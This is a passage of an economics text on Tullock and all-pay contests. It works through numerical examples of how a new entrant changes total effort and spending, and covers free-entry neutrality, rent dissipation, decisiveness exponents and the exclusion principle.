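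Total effort therefore rises by about 1/(m − 1) of the entrant's effort, where m is the number of active incumbents. With two incumbents, it rises by about the entrant's full effort, because the stronger incumbent's increase offsets the weaker one's decrease. The rise is about half the entrant's effort with three incumbents, a quarter with five and a tenth with eleven.

For a larger entrant, as long as no incumbent drops out, the fraction of its effort that survives as an increase in total effort is exactly Y₀/((m − 1)Y₁). This is a little below 1/(m − 1), because the new total, Y₁, is higher than the old one, Y₀. When an entrant of strength 6 joins the field of 10, 10 and 6, the fraction is 5.45/(2 × 5.63), or about 48 percent. When an entrant of strength 5 joins the field of 20 and 5, it is 4/4.44, or 90 percent.

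Crowding out is never complete. With everyone else's effort held fixed, an incumbent gives up less than half a unit for each unit that a rival adds. Its best response, √(vE) − E, has a slope of ½√(v/E) − 1, which is always above −½ because E is below v for any active player. Crowding out can approach 100 percent only when the entrant faces many active incumbents. For example, against 100 incumbents of strength 10, an entrant of strength 15 supplies 3.36 units, about a third of the total, but raises the total by only 0.03.

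Hinnosaar (2018), in *Optimal sequential contests*, reaches a similar conclusion about contests in which identical players choose their efforts in turn and may see what earlier players did. Near the equilibrium, later players respond to extra effort by earlier players by cutting their own, but by less than the amount added. If a player could lower the total by raising its own effort, it would profit from doing so, so it would not yet be at its best choice.

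This gives early players a reason to work harder than they would if everyone chose at the same time, because their extra effort discourages later players. Hinnosaar calculates that five players moving one after another supply more effort in total than 24 moving simultaneously. An incumbent with less than half of the total effort would ease off in the simultaneous contest, but it may have a reason to work harder if it can commit its effort before the newcomer chooses. The order of moves makes no difference between two identical players, because each supplies exactly half of the total, and at that point neither responds to a small change in the other's effort.

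### Which incumbents drop out

An incumbent leaves the contest when the players stronger than it would, without its help, supply a total at least as high as its own strength. Let w be its strength, j the number of stronger incumbents and Σ(1/v) the sum of those incumbents' reciprocals. An entrant of strength e drives it out if

1/e ≤ j/w − Σ(1/v)

For the player of strength 6 facing two of strength 10, the right side is 2/6 − 2/10 = 2/15, which gives the threshold of 7.5 from the previous section. In the field of 20 and 5, the right side is 1/5 − 1/20 = 3/20, so an entrant needs a strength of 6.67 to drive out the follower.

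With only three players, the condition is that the weakest stays out if its cost-to-value ratio, the reciprocal of its strength, is greater than the sum of the other two players' ratios (*Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation*, 2026). The follower of strength 5 has a ratio of 0.2 and the leader has one of 0.05, so the follower leaves if the entrant's ratio is below 0.15.

An incumbent reduces its effort gradually before dropping out. The player of strength 6 supplies 0.50 before entry, 0.35 against an entrant of strength 6 and 0.11 against one of strength 7. After it drops out, only two incumbents are left to ease off, so further effort by the entrant raises the total by more. An extra unit of the entrant's effort adds about 0.42 to the total just before the exit, when the entrant has a 20 percent share, and about 0.71 just after. This is why 55 percent of the near-peer's effort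 is a net addition to the total, compared with only half for a barely active entrant in the same field.

The number of weak incumbents does not affect when they leave, because players of equal strength drop out at the same point. Suppose a leader of strength 20 faces three followers of strength 5 instead of one. Total effort is 3/(1/20 + 3/5), or about 4.62. An entrant of strength 10 drives out all three followers and raises the total to 6.67. The number of active players falls from four to two while total effort rises by 44 percent, so counting active players would be a misleading way to judge how intense the contest had become.

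These changes work in reverse when a strong player leaves. Suppose three players of strength 10 are keeping out one of strength 6, and one of the three quits. The other two each raise their effort by 0.26, and the weak player returns with an effort of 0.50. Total effort therefore falls by only 1.21, less than the 2.22 that the departing player had been supplying.

### When an incumbent's effort stays the same

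An active incumbent's effort does not change if the entrant is too weak to take part. It can also stay the same when total effort rises sharply. By the formula above, this happens when the old and new totals add up to the incumbent's strength, or equivalently when its old and new shares add up to one. In the field of 20 and 5, an entrant of strength 80 raises total effort from 4 to 16, and 4 + 16 = 20, the leader's strength. The leader supplies 3.2 in both cases, though its chance of winning drops from 80 to 20 percent. Someone who looked only at the leader's budget would wrongly conclude that entry had no effect on total effort.

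Third, an active entrant can displace other players and leave total effort unchanged. This can happen when weaker players are free to join or leave the contest, as economists usually assume for the long run.

### Free entry and the neutrality result

The calculations so far fix the set of incumbents, who can reduce their effort to zero, and let no other players join. *Aggregate Oligopoly Games with Entry* (Anderson, Erkal and Piccinin, 2013) studies games with a supply of potential entrants. Each player first decides whether to pay a fixed entry cost. Those that have paid then see who has joined and choose their efforts simultaneously. Some players, the insiders, are always in the game. The others, the fringe, are identical and keep joining until the last one only breaks even.

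Their neutrality result states that a change among the insiders has no effect on the total, provided that at least one fringe player is active before and after the change. The proof has three steps:

- A player's best possible payoff depends only on the total, and it falls as the total rises.
- Fringe players join until this payoff just covers the entry cost, which happens at only one level of the total.
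- That level depends on the fringe's own payoffs and entry cost, so nothing that happens to the insiders can move it.

The number of fringe players adjusts to keep total effort the same. If the insiders want to supply more at that total, some fringe players leave. Because the total doesn't change, insiders not directly affected by the change keep the same efforts and payoffs. The result also covers the arrival of a strong newcomer, because Anderson and his co-authors note that an insider can be inactive before or after the change.

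In the lottery contest, an active player's expected payoff before entry costs is s² times the value it puts on the prize. Suppose that each fringe player has a strength of 10 and an entry cost of 4 percent of the prize. It breaks even when s² = 0.04, so its share must be 20 percent. The share function then gives the total:

1 − Y/10 = 0.2

Y = 8

Five fringe players, each with a share of 20 percent and an effort of 1.6, produce a total effort of 8. If an entrant of strength 20 joins, its share at that total is 1 − 8/20 = 60 percent, which leaves 40 percent for the fringe, enough for two players. Three of the five leave, and total effort stays at 8. The entrant supplies 4.8, as much as the three who left had supplied together.

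| Fringe players alongside the entrant | Total effort | Each fringe player's share | Its payoff before the entry cost (% of prize) | Its payoff after the entry cost (% of prize) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.09 | 9.1% | 0.8 | −3.2 |
| 4 | 8.89 | 11.1% | 1.2 | −2.8 |
| 3 | 8.57 | 14.3% | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| 2 | 8.00 | 20.0% | 4.0 | 0 |

The first row also describes the short run. If the five fringe players have already paid an entry cost they cannot recover, they stay and total effort rises to 9.09. Neutrality applies once players must decide again whether to pay, for example when they need to replace their equipment or enter the next contest. Whether entry raises total effort can therefore depend on how long after the newcomer arrives one measures that effort.

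Anderson and colleagues apply the result to lobbying and research. A more efficient lobbyist displaces others without changing the chance that some lobbyist succeeds, and total entry costs fall. In a patent race, subsidizing some laboratories speeds up innovation in the short run, but in the long run fewer other laboratories enter and the rate of innovation returns to its old level.

The half-share rule fails in the patent race they use, where each laboratory pays a running cost until someone makes the discovery. A new rival shortens the race, so each laboratory expects to pay for less time and works harder, even if its share is small. The rule applies when each player's choice of effort fixes its whole cost, as in the lottery contest. Neutrality holds in both kinds of contest because it depends only on the fringe breaking even.

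### When neutrality fails

An entrant leaves total effort unchanged only if some fringe players stay in the contest. In the example, an entrant of strength 40 would take 80 percent of a total effort of 8, leaving room for one fringe player. A stronger entrant would leave room for none, and the fringe's entry cost would no longer determine the total. Two entrants of strength 20 would also drive out all five fringe players, because at a total of 8 each would take 60 percent, or 120 percent combined. Total effort would then rise to 10.

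Crowding out is complete only if the potential entrants also have the same entry cost. In the more realistic case where costs differ, it is strong but incomplete. Suppose three of the five fringe players pay only 2 percent of the prize to enter, while the other two and everyone still outside pay 4 percent. Before the newcomer arrives, all five take part and total effort is 8. Afterwards the two with the higher cost leave, but the other three earn 2.04 percent each, enough to cover their cost, and total effort rises to 8.57. Anderson and his co-authors prove that, when entry costs differ, an insider that competes more aggressively raises total effort and reduces the number of active players.

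Total effort also changes if the newcomer affects the fringe's strength. If the newcomer's methods spread and raise that strength from 10 to 12, with the same entry cost, total effort becomes 12 × 0.8 = 9.6.

The basic result allows the number of fringe players to be a fraction. An entrant of strength 25 would contribute 68 percent of a total effort of 8, leaving room for 1.6 fringe players. If two stayed, each would earn 2.8 percent of the prize, too little to break even, so only one stays. Total effort is then 1/(1/25 + 1/10), or about 7.14, which is lower than before the entrant arrived. Entry can never lower total effort when the set of incumbents is fixed. Anderson and his co-authors show that, in games where players do less when their rivals do more, the total can fall short of the break-even level by at most one fringe player's effort. In the example, that limit is 1.6 and the shortfall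 is 0.86.

The fall is larger if the newcomer can commit its effort before the fringe decides whether to join. Suppose the newcomer of strength 20 commits slightly more than 6.4. Even with its best response, a lone fringe player would have just under a 20 percent chance of winning, too low to cover its entry cost. No fringe player joins, so the newcomer wins for certain and total effort is about 6.4 instead of 8. The newcomer prefers to commit first because its expected payoff before the entry cost is about 13.6, compared with 7.2 when it chooses at the same time as the fringe.

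Anderson, Erkal and Piccinin (2019), in *Aggregative Games and Oligopoly Theory*, avoid the problem of fractional players by assuming a fringe of firms, each too small to noticeably affect the total. The neutrality result still holds if some of these firms are active both before and after the change.

Both papers also assume that the firms' profits do not affect demand. If consumers receive and spend the profits, a change that raises total profits also raises the total. A contest for a prize of fixed value avoids this problem.

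According to the paper, its approach builds in neutrality by assuming that every player competes equally with every other. Where players mainly compete with their closest rivals, a newcomer affects some incumbents much more than others, and a single total no longer describes what each player faces.

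## Why a very strong entrant can lower total spending

In the lottery contest, entry never lowers total effort, but it can lower total spending when players compete for the same prize and pay different amounts per unit of effort. A very strong entrant pays little per unit and leads its rivals, who pay more, to exert less effort.

### Spending as a fraction of the prize

Let the prize be worth V to every player, so that a player with unit cost c has a strength of V/c. Its share function is then s = 1 − cY/V, which means that cY equals V(1 − s). The player supplies sY units of effort and pays c for each, so it spends

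x = c × sY = V × s(1 − s)

A player's spending therefore depends only on the prize and the player's share of total effort. It peaks at a quarter of the prize, when that share is half. A player with an 80 percent share spends as much as one with a 20 percent share, because it supplies four times as much effort at a quarter of the unit cost.

Adding up all the players' spending gives total spending, X. Since the shares add up to one,

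X/V = Σs(1 − s) = 1 − Σs²

Cornes and Hartley derive this fraction as their measure of rent dissipation. The sum of squared shares is the Herfindahl index, a common measure of market concentration. It equals 1/m when m players have equal shares and approaches 1 as one player's share approaches 1. Players spend less in total when the contest is more concentrated.

To write the fraction in terms of costs, recall that total effort is Y = (m − 1)V/Σc when m players are active. Each active player's share is then 1 − (m − 1)c/Σc. Squaring the shares and adding them gives

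Σs² = 2 − m + (m − 1)² Σc²/(Σc)²

and therefore

X/V = (m − 1)[1 − (m − 1)Σc²/(Σc)²]

If every player's unit cost halves, total effort doubles but total spending stays the same. A change in costs affects the fraction of the prize that players spend only if it changes their costs relative to one another.

Cornes and Hartley also rewrite the fraction as

X/V = (m − 1)/m − Σ(s − 1/m)²

The last term is never negative, and it is zero only if the active players have equal shares. With m active players, total spending therefore cannot exceed (m − 1)/m of the prize, and it reaches that limit only when they are equally strong. The limit is half of the prize for two active players, two thirds for three and nine tenths for ten.

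Unequal players can spend far less than the ceiling. Cornes and Hartley (2002), in *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs*, show that two players with unit costs c₁ and c₂ together spend 2c₁c₂/(c₁ + c₂)² of the prize. They spend 32 percent of the prize if one has four times the other's unit cost, and about 17 percent if one has ten times the other's. The fraction approaches zero as the ratio of the higher cost to the lower grows.

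### Two incumbents and a stronger and stronger entrant

Suppose two incumbents of strength 10 compete for a prize of 10, so each has a unit cost of 1. Without entry, each spends 2.5, for a total of 5. If an entrant of strength 20 joins, its unit cost is 0.5, so the three unit costs sum to 2.5 and their squares sum to 2.25. Total spending is then 2 × (1 − 2 × 2.25/2.5²) = 0.56 of the prize, or 5.60.

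| Entrant's strength | Total effort | Incumbents' spending | Entrant's spending | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No entrant | 5.00 | 5.00 | – | 5.00 |
| 10 | 6.67 | 4.44 | 2.22 | 6.67 |
| 20 | 8.00 | 3.20 | 2.40 | 5.60 |
| 25 | 8.33 | 2.78 | 2.22 | 5.00 |
| 40 | 8.89 | 1.98 | 1.73 | 3.70 |

(Some rows differ by 0.01 because of rounding.)

Total effort rises with the entrant's strength throughout the table. Total spending peaks when the entrant is as strong as the incumbents, returns to its original level when the entrant is 2.5 times as strong, and falls below that level for stronger entrants. An entrant of strength 40 raises total effort by 78 percent and lowers total spending by 26 percent.

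Most of the drop in total spending comes from the incumbents. They spend 2.47 less against an entrant of strength 40 than against an equal entrant of strength 10, while the entrant spends 0.49 less. The stronger entrant spends less even though it supplies about three times as much effort, because each unit costs it a quarter as much.

A weak entrant, unlike a strong one, raises the average cost of effort. An entrant of strength 6 raises total effort by 0.45 but total spending by 0.79, because it pays more per unit of effort than the incumbents do.

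A strong player spends little because it wants to keep as much of the prize as it can. In *Transforming talent into performance*, Henriques Pereira and Lang (2025) model a sports league with two clubs that differ in how well they turn talent into results. If two otherwise equal clubs maximise profit and one becomes more efficient, it spends less on talent. If the clubs instead maximise wins and spend all their revenue, the more efficient club spends more. The fall in spending therefore depends on the strong entrant caring about how much of the prize it keeps as well as about winning.

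### How strong the entrant must be to lower spending

The strength needed to lower spending depends on the number of incumbents. If there are m equal incumbents and the entrant takes a share s, each incumbent is left with (1 − s)/m, so the sum of squared shares is s² + (1 − s)²/m. Spending falls when this sum exceeds its old value, 1/m, which happens when s is greater than 2/(m + 1). By the share functions, the entrant must be more than (m² + 1)/(m(m − 1)) times as strong as each incumbent to take such a share.

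| Equal incumbents | Fraction of the prize spent before entry | Entrant lowers spending if its strength is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2.50 times theirs |
| 3 | 67% | 1.67 times theirs |
| 5 | 80% | 1.30 times theirs |
| 10 | 90% | 1.12 times theirs |

In a crowded contest, an entrant needs only a small advantage to lower total spending. Ten equal incumbents already spend 90 percent of the prize, and an equal entrant could raise this only to 91 percent. As the entrant's advantage grows, its effect quickly outweighs that small increase.

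An entrant stronger than every incumbent can still raise spending if one incumbent was already dominant. In the field of 20 and 5 from the previous section, the incumbents spend 6.4 if the prize is worth 20. An entrant of strength 20 raises spending to 10. An entrant of strength 80 instead leaves it at 6.4, because the entrant then has the 80 percent share that the leader had before. To lower spending in this field, an entrant must be more than four times as strong as the leader.

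The fall in spending also depends on there being only one strong entrant. If a second player of strength 40 joins the first against two incumbents of strength 10, the incumbents drop out. The two strong players together spend 5, as much as the incumbents spent before either arrived, but total effort is 20 instead of 5. A third player of strength 40 raises total spending to 6.67. Cornes and Hartley prove that total spending approaches the full value of the prize as the number of players of the strongest type grows.

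Adding many weaker players does not have this effect. Even if the number of players of strength 10 grows without limit, a single player of strength 100 still accounts for at least 90 percent of total effort, so total spending cannot exceed 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent of the prize. Without the strong player, the weak players would together spend nearly the whole value of the prize.

Entry costs change the amount of spending but need not prevent the fall. Cornes and Hartley (2002) argue that total spending should include entry fees. They show that players use up nearly the whole prize when entry costs are small and there are many potential entrants of every type. This result does not apply to a strong newcomer that nobody can match. In the free-entry example from the previous section, the five fringe players use up the whole prize of 10, spending 8 on effort and 2 on entry. A newcomer of strength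 20 leaves total effort unchanged, but spending falls to 6.4, plus whatever the newcomer pays to enter. The newcomer keeps the rest as profit.

*Crowding-out in productive and redistributive rent-seeking* (2007) also questions the conventional view that spending rises with the number and productivity of potential players. In its model, as in the free-entry example, players decide whether to enter before they choose their efforts.

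### When the entrant is strong because it values the prize more

Matros found that adding a player increases rent dissipation. But his players differ only in how much they value the prize, so total spending equals total effort and cannot fall when another player enters.

Suppose the entrant of strength 40 values the prize at 40 and has a unit cost of 1, like the incumbents. Total effort is again 8.89, but each unit of effort now costs the entrant 1, so total spending also rises to 8.89. If the entrant instead values the prize at 20 and has a unit cost of 0.5, total spending is 5.43, slightly above the original 5. A strong entrant's effect on spending therefore depends on how much of its strength comes from a high prize value and how much from a low unit cost.

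When valuations differ, who wins also matters. Hurley (1998), in *Rent dissipation and efficiency in a contest with asymmetric valuations*, proposes measuring the fraction of the greatest obtainable benefit that the contest captures, and finds that this measure can contradict rent dissipation. Before the entrant that values the prize at 40 arrives, the two incumbents gain 5 of a possible 10 after subtracting their spending, or 50 percent. After it enters, the prize is worth 33.3 to the winner on average, and subtracting the 8.89 that the players spend leaves 24.4 of a possible 40, or 61 percent. Entry thus increases rent dissipation, but the contest captures a larger share of the available benefit because the prize usually goes to the player that values it most.

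### Choosing between effort and spending

Total spending measures the resources a contest uses, and total effort measures the progress it makes if all the players' work is useful, as when several laboratories publish their findings. With the entrant of strength 40, the contest uses fewer resources and makes more progress.

If only the winner's work is useful, the winner's average effort is a better measure than total effort or total spending. It is the sum of each player's effort times its chance of winning, which equals Y × Σs². With only the two incumbents, it is 2.5. An equally strong entrant lowers it to 2.22, even though total effort and total spending both rise, because three players now divide the work. An entrant of strength 40 raises it to 5.60.

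Other contest models also distinguish players' spending from their performance. Kirkegaard (2023), in *Financial Constraints and Multivariate Incomplete Information in the Mixture Model of Contests*, studies players who differ in their budgets and in how much they value the prize. When the players who value the prize most also tend to have the largest budgets, each type of player spends less but has higher expected performance.

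### Unequal abilities when effort gets more expensive

The results so far assume that each player's unit cost is constant. If each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, players spend a smaller share of the prize. According to *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026), N equal players who pay xᵞ for an effort of x spend (1/γ) × (N − 1)/N of the prize in total. With γ = 2, they spend half as much as in the lottery contest with constant unit costs.

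Rising unit costs also make it harder for a strong entrant to lower total spending, because each extra unit of effort costs it more than the last. With γ = 2 and two equal incumbents, the entrant must still take more than two thirds of total effort to lower spending. To reach that share, its cost of producing any given amount of effort must be less than a tenth of an incumbent's, compared with two fifths when unit costs are constant.

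Ryvkin (2013), in *Heterogeneity of Players and Aggregate Effort in Contests*, studies a related question, how total effort changes when players' abilities become more unequal but their average ability stays the same. He finds that the effect depends on the curvature of the cost of effort. More unequal abilities raise total effort if the cost is not too steep and lower it if the cost is steep enough, whether or not players know each other's abilities.

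Ryvkin starts from a contest between equal players and calculates how small differences in ability change total effort. A linear approximation shows no effect, so he adds the next term, which depends on the variance of the abilities. His result therefore applies to nearly equal players and cannot be used to predict the effect of an entrant four times as strong as the incumbents.

Unequal abilities can raise total effort while lowering total spending. Suppose two players compete for a prize of 10, and each pays c × y² for an effort of y. If c is 1 for both, total effort is 2.24 and total spending is 2.50. If c is 0.5 for one and 1.5 for the other, total effort rises to 2.40 and total spending falls to 2.32. With constant unit costs of 0.5 and 1.5, total effort would be 5, the same as for two players with a unit cost of 1.

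These comparisons keep the average cost the same. If one instead keeps the average of 1/c the same, for example by setting c to 2/3 and 2, total effort in the quadratic case falls to 2.08. Economists often argue that inequality reduces effort because the weaker player gives up and the stronger one can then relax. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, find that this argument has no robust basis in the standard models of contests where players move once and at the same time. In many of these models, inequality can raise or lower total effort, depending on which average one holds constant.

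Two of their examples are lottery contests between two players. In the first, ability multiplies the effect of a player's outlay, and a wider gap in ability always lowers the players' combined outlay. In the second, ability lowers the cost of effort, and total effort rises whenever either player becomes more able. With a common prize, the two examples describe the same contest, but the total is spending in the first and effort in the second.

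## How the effect of entry depends on how decisive spending is

The lottery contest is Tullock's rule with an exponent r of 1. For other exponents, a player that has unit cost c and spends x supplies an effort of

y = (x/c)ʳ

and its chance of winning is again its share of total effort. A player that spends twice as much as an equally efficient rival wins 59 percent of the time if r is 0.5, 67 percent if r is 1, 74 percent if r is 1.5 and 97 percent if r is 5. As r grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction. Strength still means the value a player puts on the prize divided by its unit cost, c.

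The exponent affects how much a player spends and whether it takes part at all. Suppose a player with a chance s of winning raises its spending by 1 percent. Its effort rises by about r percent, and its chance of winning by about r × s(1 − s) percentage points. If the prize is worth V, this gain equals 1 percent of rVs(1 − s), while the cost is 1 percent of the player's spending, x. At the best level of spending the two are equal:

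x = rVs(1 − s)

The player's expected payoff is then

Vs − x = Vs × (1 − r(1 − s))

which is negative if s is below 1 − 1/r. When r is 1 or less, 1 − 1/r is zero or negative, so any share of total effort is worth having, however small. When r is above 1, a player needs a share of at least (r − 1)/r to avoid a loss. At r = 1.5, for example, it needs a one-third chance of winning.

### Exponents below 1

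When r is below 1, each extra unit of spending produces less effort than the last, and players have no dropout point because the first tiny amount is extremely productive. Suppose that r is 0.5 and that three incumbents, each with a unit cost of 1, value the prize at 10, 10 and 6. Effort is then the square root of spending, and a player of strength v has the share function

s = v/(v + 2Y²)

This share shrinks as total effort, Y, grows, but it never reaches zero, so no entrant can drive an incumbent out.

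An entrant of strength 4 would stay out of the lottery contest against the same rivals, but here it wins 15.5 percent of the time and raises total effort from 2.92 to 3.30. It takes part because spending 0.0001 would supply 0.01 units of effort, giving it a chance of winning worth more than 130 times what it spent.

Large numbers of weak entrants also matter more when spending is less decisive. In the lottery contest, a thousand entrants of strength 4 would leave this field's total effort unchanged. At r = 0.5, ten such entrants raise it from 2.92 to 5.48, while a single entrant of strength 20 raises it only to 4.05.

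Cornes and Hartley find such productive first units implausible, though they acknowledge that growth theory often uses a similar assumption. But growth theory uses it to keep solutions away from zero, where the assumption is least believable. In a large contest, each player spends very little, so the results depend on how productive spending is near zero.

An alternative to Tullock's rule sets a player's effort equal to (x + k)ʳ − kʳ, where x is the player's spending and k is a positive constant. Each player then has a dropout point again. With r = 0.5 and k = 1, the three incumbents supply a total effort of 1.76, and an entrant takes part only if it values the prize at more than about 3.5. Players can also spend more in total under this rule. Under Tullock's rule with r below 1, n players spend at most r(n − 1)/n of the prize, so at r = 0.5 they never spend more than half of it, however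 many there are. Under the alternative, identical players spend nearly the whole prize once there are enough of them.

### Exponents between 1 and 2

When r is between 1 and 2, small amounts of spending achieve proportionately less than large ones, so a player either stays out or spends a substantial amount.

Each active player needs a share of at least (r − 1)/r, and the shares must add up to one, so at most r/(r − 1) players can be active. The limit is eleven players at r = 1.1, five at r = 1.25, three at r = 1.5 and two at r = 2.

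Suppose r is 1.5 and identical players with a unit cost of 1 compete for a prize of 10. By the formula above, each active player spends 15 × s(1 − s).

| Active players | Each one's chance of winning | Each one's spending | Total spending | Each one's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 3.75 | 7.50 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 33.3% | 3.33 | 10.00 | 0 |
| 4 | 25% | 2.81 | 11.25 | −0.31 |

Two incumbents spend 3.75 each on a prize of 10, or 75 percent of it in total. If a third identical player arrives, there are two kinds of equilibrium. In one, the incumbents cut their spending to 3.33 each, the newcomer spends the same, and total spending equals the prize. In the other, the incumbents keep spending 3.75 each and the newcomer stays out, because no amount of spending would bring it a profit. If it matched the incumbents' spending, for example, it would win a third of the time and lose 0.42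 on average. A fourth player could only replace one of the three, because four active players would all lose money.

Each of these outcomes is stable once the players expect it, so the theory does not determine whether entry by an equally strong third player raises total spending by one third or leaves it unchanged. Cornes and Hartley point out that any prediction here relies on strong assumptions about the players' ability to coordinate on one equilibrium. A newcomer that arrives after the incumbents have committed their budgets probably has to take their spending as given, which favours the equilibrium that keeps it out.

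The same calculation for other exponents shows how many identical players can be active, assuming there are enough of them to choose from.

| r | Smallest share an active player can have | Possible numbers of active players | Total spending (% of prize) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9.1% | 5 to 11 | 88 to 100 |
| 1.25 | 20.0% | 3 to 5 | 83 to 100 |
| 1.5 | 33.3% | 2 or 3 | 75 or 100 |
| 1.75 | 42.9% | 2 | 87.5 |
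| 2 | 50.0% | 2 | 100 |

Entry is also harder for a slightly weaker player when spending is more decisive. In the lottery contest, a newcomer can join two equal incumbents even if its unit cost is almost twice theirs. At r = 1.4, its unit cost can be at most about 4 percent higher. At r = 1.5, all three can compete only if each has a share of exactly one third, so the newcomer must be exactly as strong as the incumbents.

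### Weaker players in and stronger players out

In the lottery contest, if a player is active, everyone stronger is active too. This no longer holds when r is above 1, because a player's decision to take part depends on how much effort its rivals supply without it. Cornes and Hartley show that a player of strength v takes part only if that effort is no higher than

vʳ(r − 1)ʳ⁻¹/rʳ

At r = 1.5, this limit is 12.17 for a player of strength 10 and 14.04 for one of strength 11. In one equilibrium, two players of strength 10 supply 7.26 units of effort each. Their total of 14.52 exceeds the limit for the player of strength 11, so it stays out. In another equilibrium, the player of strength 11 and one player of strength 10 supply 15.52 together, which keeps out the other player of strength 10. The stronger player stays out in the first equilibrium because it would face two active rivals, while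 each of those rivals faces only one.

A strong enough player cannot be kept out in this way. Two players of strength 10 can exclude a newcomer of strength up to 11.25, and three can exclude one of strength up to 13.1. Cornes and Hartley write that when r/(r − 1) is a whole number, that many players of any one type can be the only active players, but their own condition for staying out implies that this is true only if the excluded players are not much stronger than the active ones.

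*The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) expresses the same idea in terms of total effort, including the player's own, and divides the possible totals into three ranges. At r = 1.5, a player of strength 10 must take part if total effort is below 12.17 and must stay out if it is above 18.26. Between these levels, either choice can be right. For example, a total of 14.52 can come from the player and one rival contributing 7.26 each, or entirely from two rivals while the player stays out.

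Entry can therefore lower total effort when r is above 1. Suppose three players of strength 10 are all active at r = 1.5, for a total effort of 18.26. An entrant of strength 14 is too strong for them to exclude, but it cannot be active alongside two or three of them, because three active players must have equal shares. In every equilibrium, only the entrant and one incumbent are active, with shares of 62 and 38 percent, and total effort falls to 17.55. If only two incumbents had been active before entry, the same entrant would have raised total effort from 14.52 to 17.55.

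If the entrant is stronger still, there may be no equilibrium in which each player chooses a fixed amount. Two players have such an equilibrium only if the ratio of their strengths, raised to the power r, is no more than 1/(r − 1). At r = 1.5, the stronger player can be at most 1.59 times as strong as the weaker one. Beyond that, the weaker player's share would be under a third, and it would do better to drop out. But then the stronger player would cut its spending to almost nothing, and the weaker player would want to return.

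If r is above 2 for every player, no contest has an equilibrium of this kind. Two or more players cannot all be active, because each would need to account for more than half of total effort, and a player with no active rivals would keep cutting its spending.

*The Complexity of Tullock Contests* also lets exponents differ between players and analyzes how hard it is to find an equilibrium. Players with exponents of 1 or less are easy to handle because total effort determines what each of them does. At most one player with an exponent above 2 can be active, so there are few cases to check. Players with exponents between 1 and 2 make the problem hard because each of them may or may not be active. With twenty such players, there are about a million possible sets of active players, and with forty there are about a trillion.

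The paper proves that, when there are many players of this kind, deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. The paper's algorithm can still find approximate equilibria in a reasonable time, but that time rises quickly with the precision required. With only a few players, as in the examples here, one can check every list.

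### The all-pay auction

In an all-pay auction, no player can settle on a fixed amount to spend, because a rival who knew the amount would either spend slightly more and win or spend nothing. Players therefore randomise their spending, or bids, over a range of amounts.

Suppose that unit costs are 1, so that a player's strength is the value it puts on the prize and total effort equals total spending. Let v₁ be the highest strength and v₂ the second highest. If no other player is as strong as the second, the equilibrium has three features:

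- The strongest player's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and v₂.
- The second player bids nothing with probability (v₁ − v₂)/v₁, and otherwise its bid is also equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and v₂.
- Everyone else bids nothing.

Neither bidder can do better by changing its strategy. If the second player bids x, it beats the strongest player with probability x/v₂. That chance is worth x to the second player, so it breaks even on every bid in the range. The strongest player wins with a bid of x with probability (v₁ − v₂ + x)/v₁, so its expected payoff is v₁ − v₂ whichever bid it chooses. A weaker third player would lose money on any bid, because it values the same chance of winning less than the second player does.

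The strongest player bids v₂/2 on average. The second bids the same amount on average when it takes part, which happens with probability v₂/v₁. Total spending is therefore

v₂/2 + (v₂/v₁) × v₂/2 = v₂(v₁ + v₂)/(2v₁)

Only the two highest strengths appear in this formula, so an entrant changes total spending only if it is stronger than the second-strongest incumbent, except when there are ties.

Two incumbents of strength 10 together spend 10 × 20/20 = 10 on average, the entire value of the prize. An entrant of strength 8 bids nothing, so total spending stays at 10. An entrant of strength 20 makes v₁ = 20 and v₂ = 10, so average total spending falls to 10 × 30/40 = 7.5. The entrant bids 5 on average, as much as each incumbent did before. One incumbent bids half as much on average as before, because it stays out half the time, and the other drops out.

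Total spending in the field of 20 and 5 is only 5 × 25/40 ≈ 3.1, because the follower stays out three quarters of the time and the leader never needs to bid more than 5. An entrant as strong as the leader raises total spending to 20.

| Entrant's strength | Lottery, incumbents 10 and 10 | All-pay auction, incumbents 10 and 10 | Lottery, incumbents 20 and 5 | All-pay auction, incumbents 20 and 5 |
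|---|---|---|---|---|
| No entrant | 5.00 | 10.00 | 4.00 | 3.13 |
| 8 | 6.15 | 10.00 | 5.71 | 5.60 |
| 10 | 6.67 | 10.00 | 6.67 | 7.50 |
| 20 | 8.00 | 7.50 | 10.00 | 20.00 |
| 80 | 9.41 | 5.63 | 16.00 | 12.50 |

In the lottery contest, total effort rises with the entrant's strength in both fields. In the all-pay auction, total effort is highest when the two strongest players are equal, so an entrant stronger than two equally strong incumbents lowers it. If the players instead compete for the same prize of 10 and the entrant of strength 20 is stronger because of a lower unit cost, total effort still falls to 7.5 and total spending falls to 5.

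The figures of 7.5 and 5.63 for the field of 10 and 10 are maximums because the two incumbents tie for second place. In *The all-pay auction with complete information*, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) found every equilibrium of the game. When one strong player faces several equal weaker ones, there are infinitely many equilibria, in which different numbers of the weaker players bid. They corrected earlier claims, including one that only two players would bid in this case. Total spending is highest when only one of the weaker players bids and lowest when they all follow the same strategy.

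If a player of strength 10 joins players of strengths 20 and 10, total spending can stay at 7.5 or fall by up to 3.5 percent, to 7.24, depending on the equilibrium. At the lowest total, the two weaker players together bid 0.26 more on average than one of them would alone, but the strongest player bids 0.52 less. When two or more players tie for strongest, total spending is the same in every equilibrium, so adding a third player of strength 10 to two others of strength 10 leaves the total at 10.

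### The exclusion principle

Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993) had already used the formula for total spending to show that a politician awarding a favour can collect more from lobbyists by barring the one that values it most. In their model, the favour goes to the lobbyist that contributes the most, and the politician keeps everyone's contributions because returning the losers' money would make it obvious that the favour was for sale. With lobbyists of strength 20, 10 and 10, barring the strongest raises expected contributions from at most 7.5 to 10. This result, called the exclusion principle, is the reverse of the case in which a strong newcomer lowers total spending.

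Whether a very strong entrant lowers total spending depends on how evenly matched the two strongest incumbents are. Let their strengths be v₁ and v₂, and let k be v₂/v₁. Before entry, total spending is

v₂(v₁ + v₂)/(2v₁) = v₁(k + k²)/2

An entrant of strength w, above v₁, becomes the strongest player and pushes the former leader into second place. Total spending becomes

v₁(w + v₁)/(2w) = v₁(1 + v₁/w)/2

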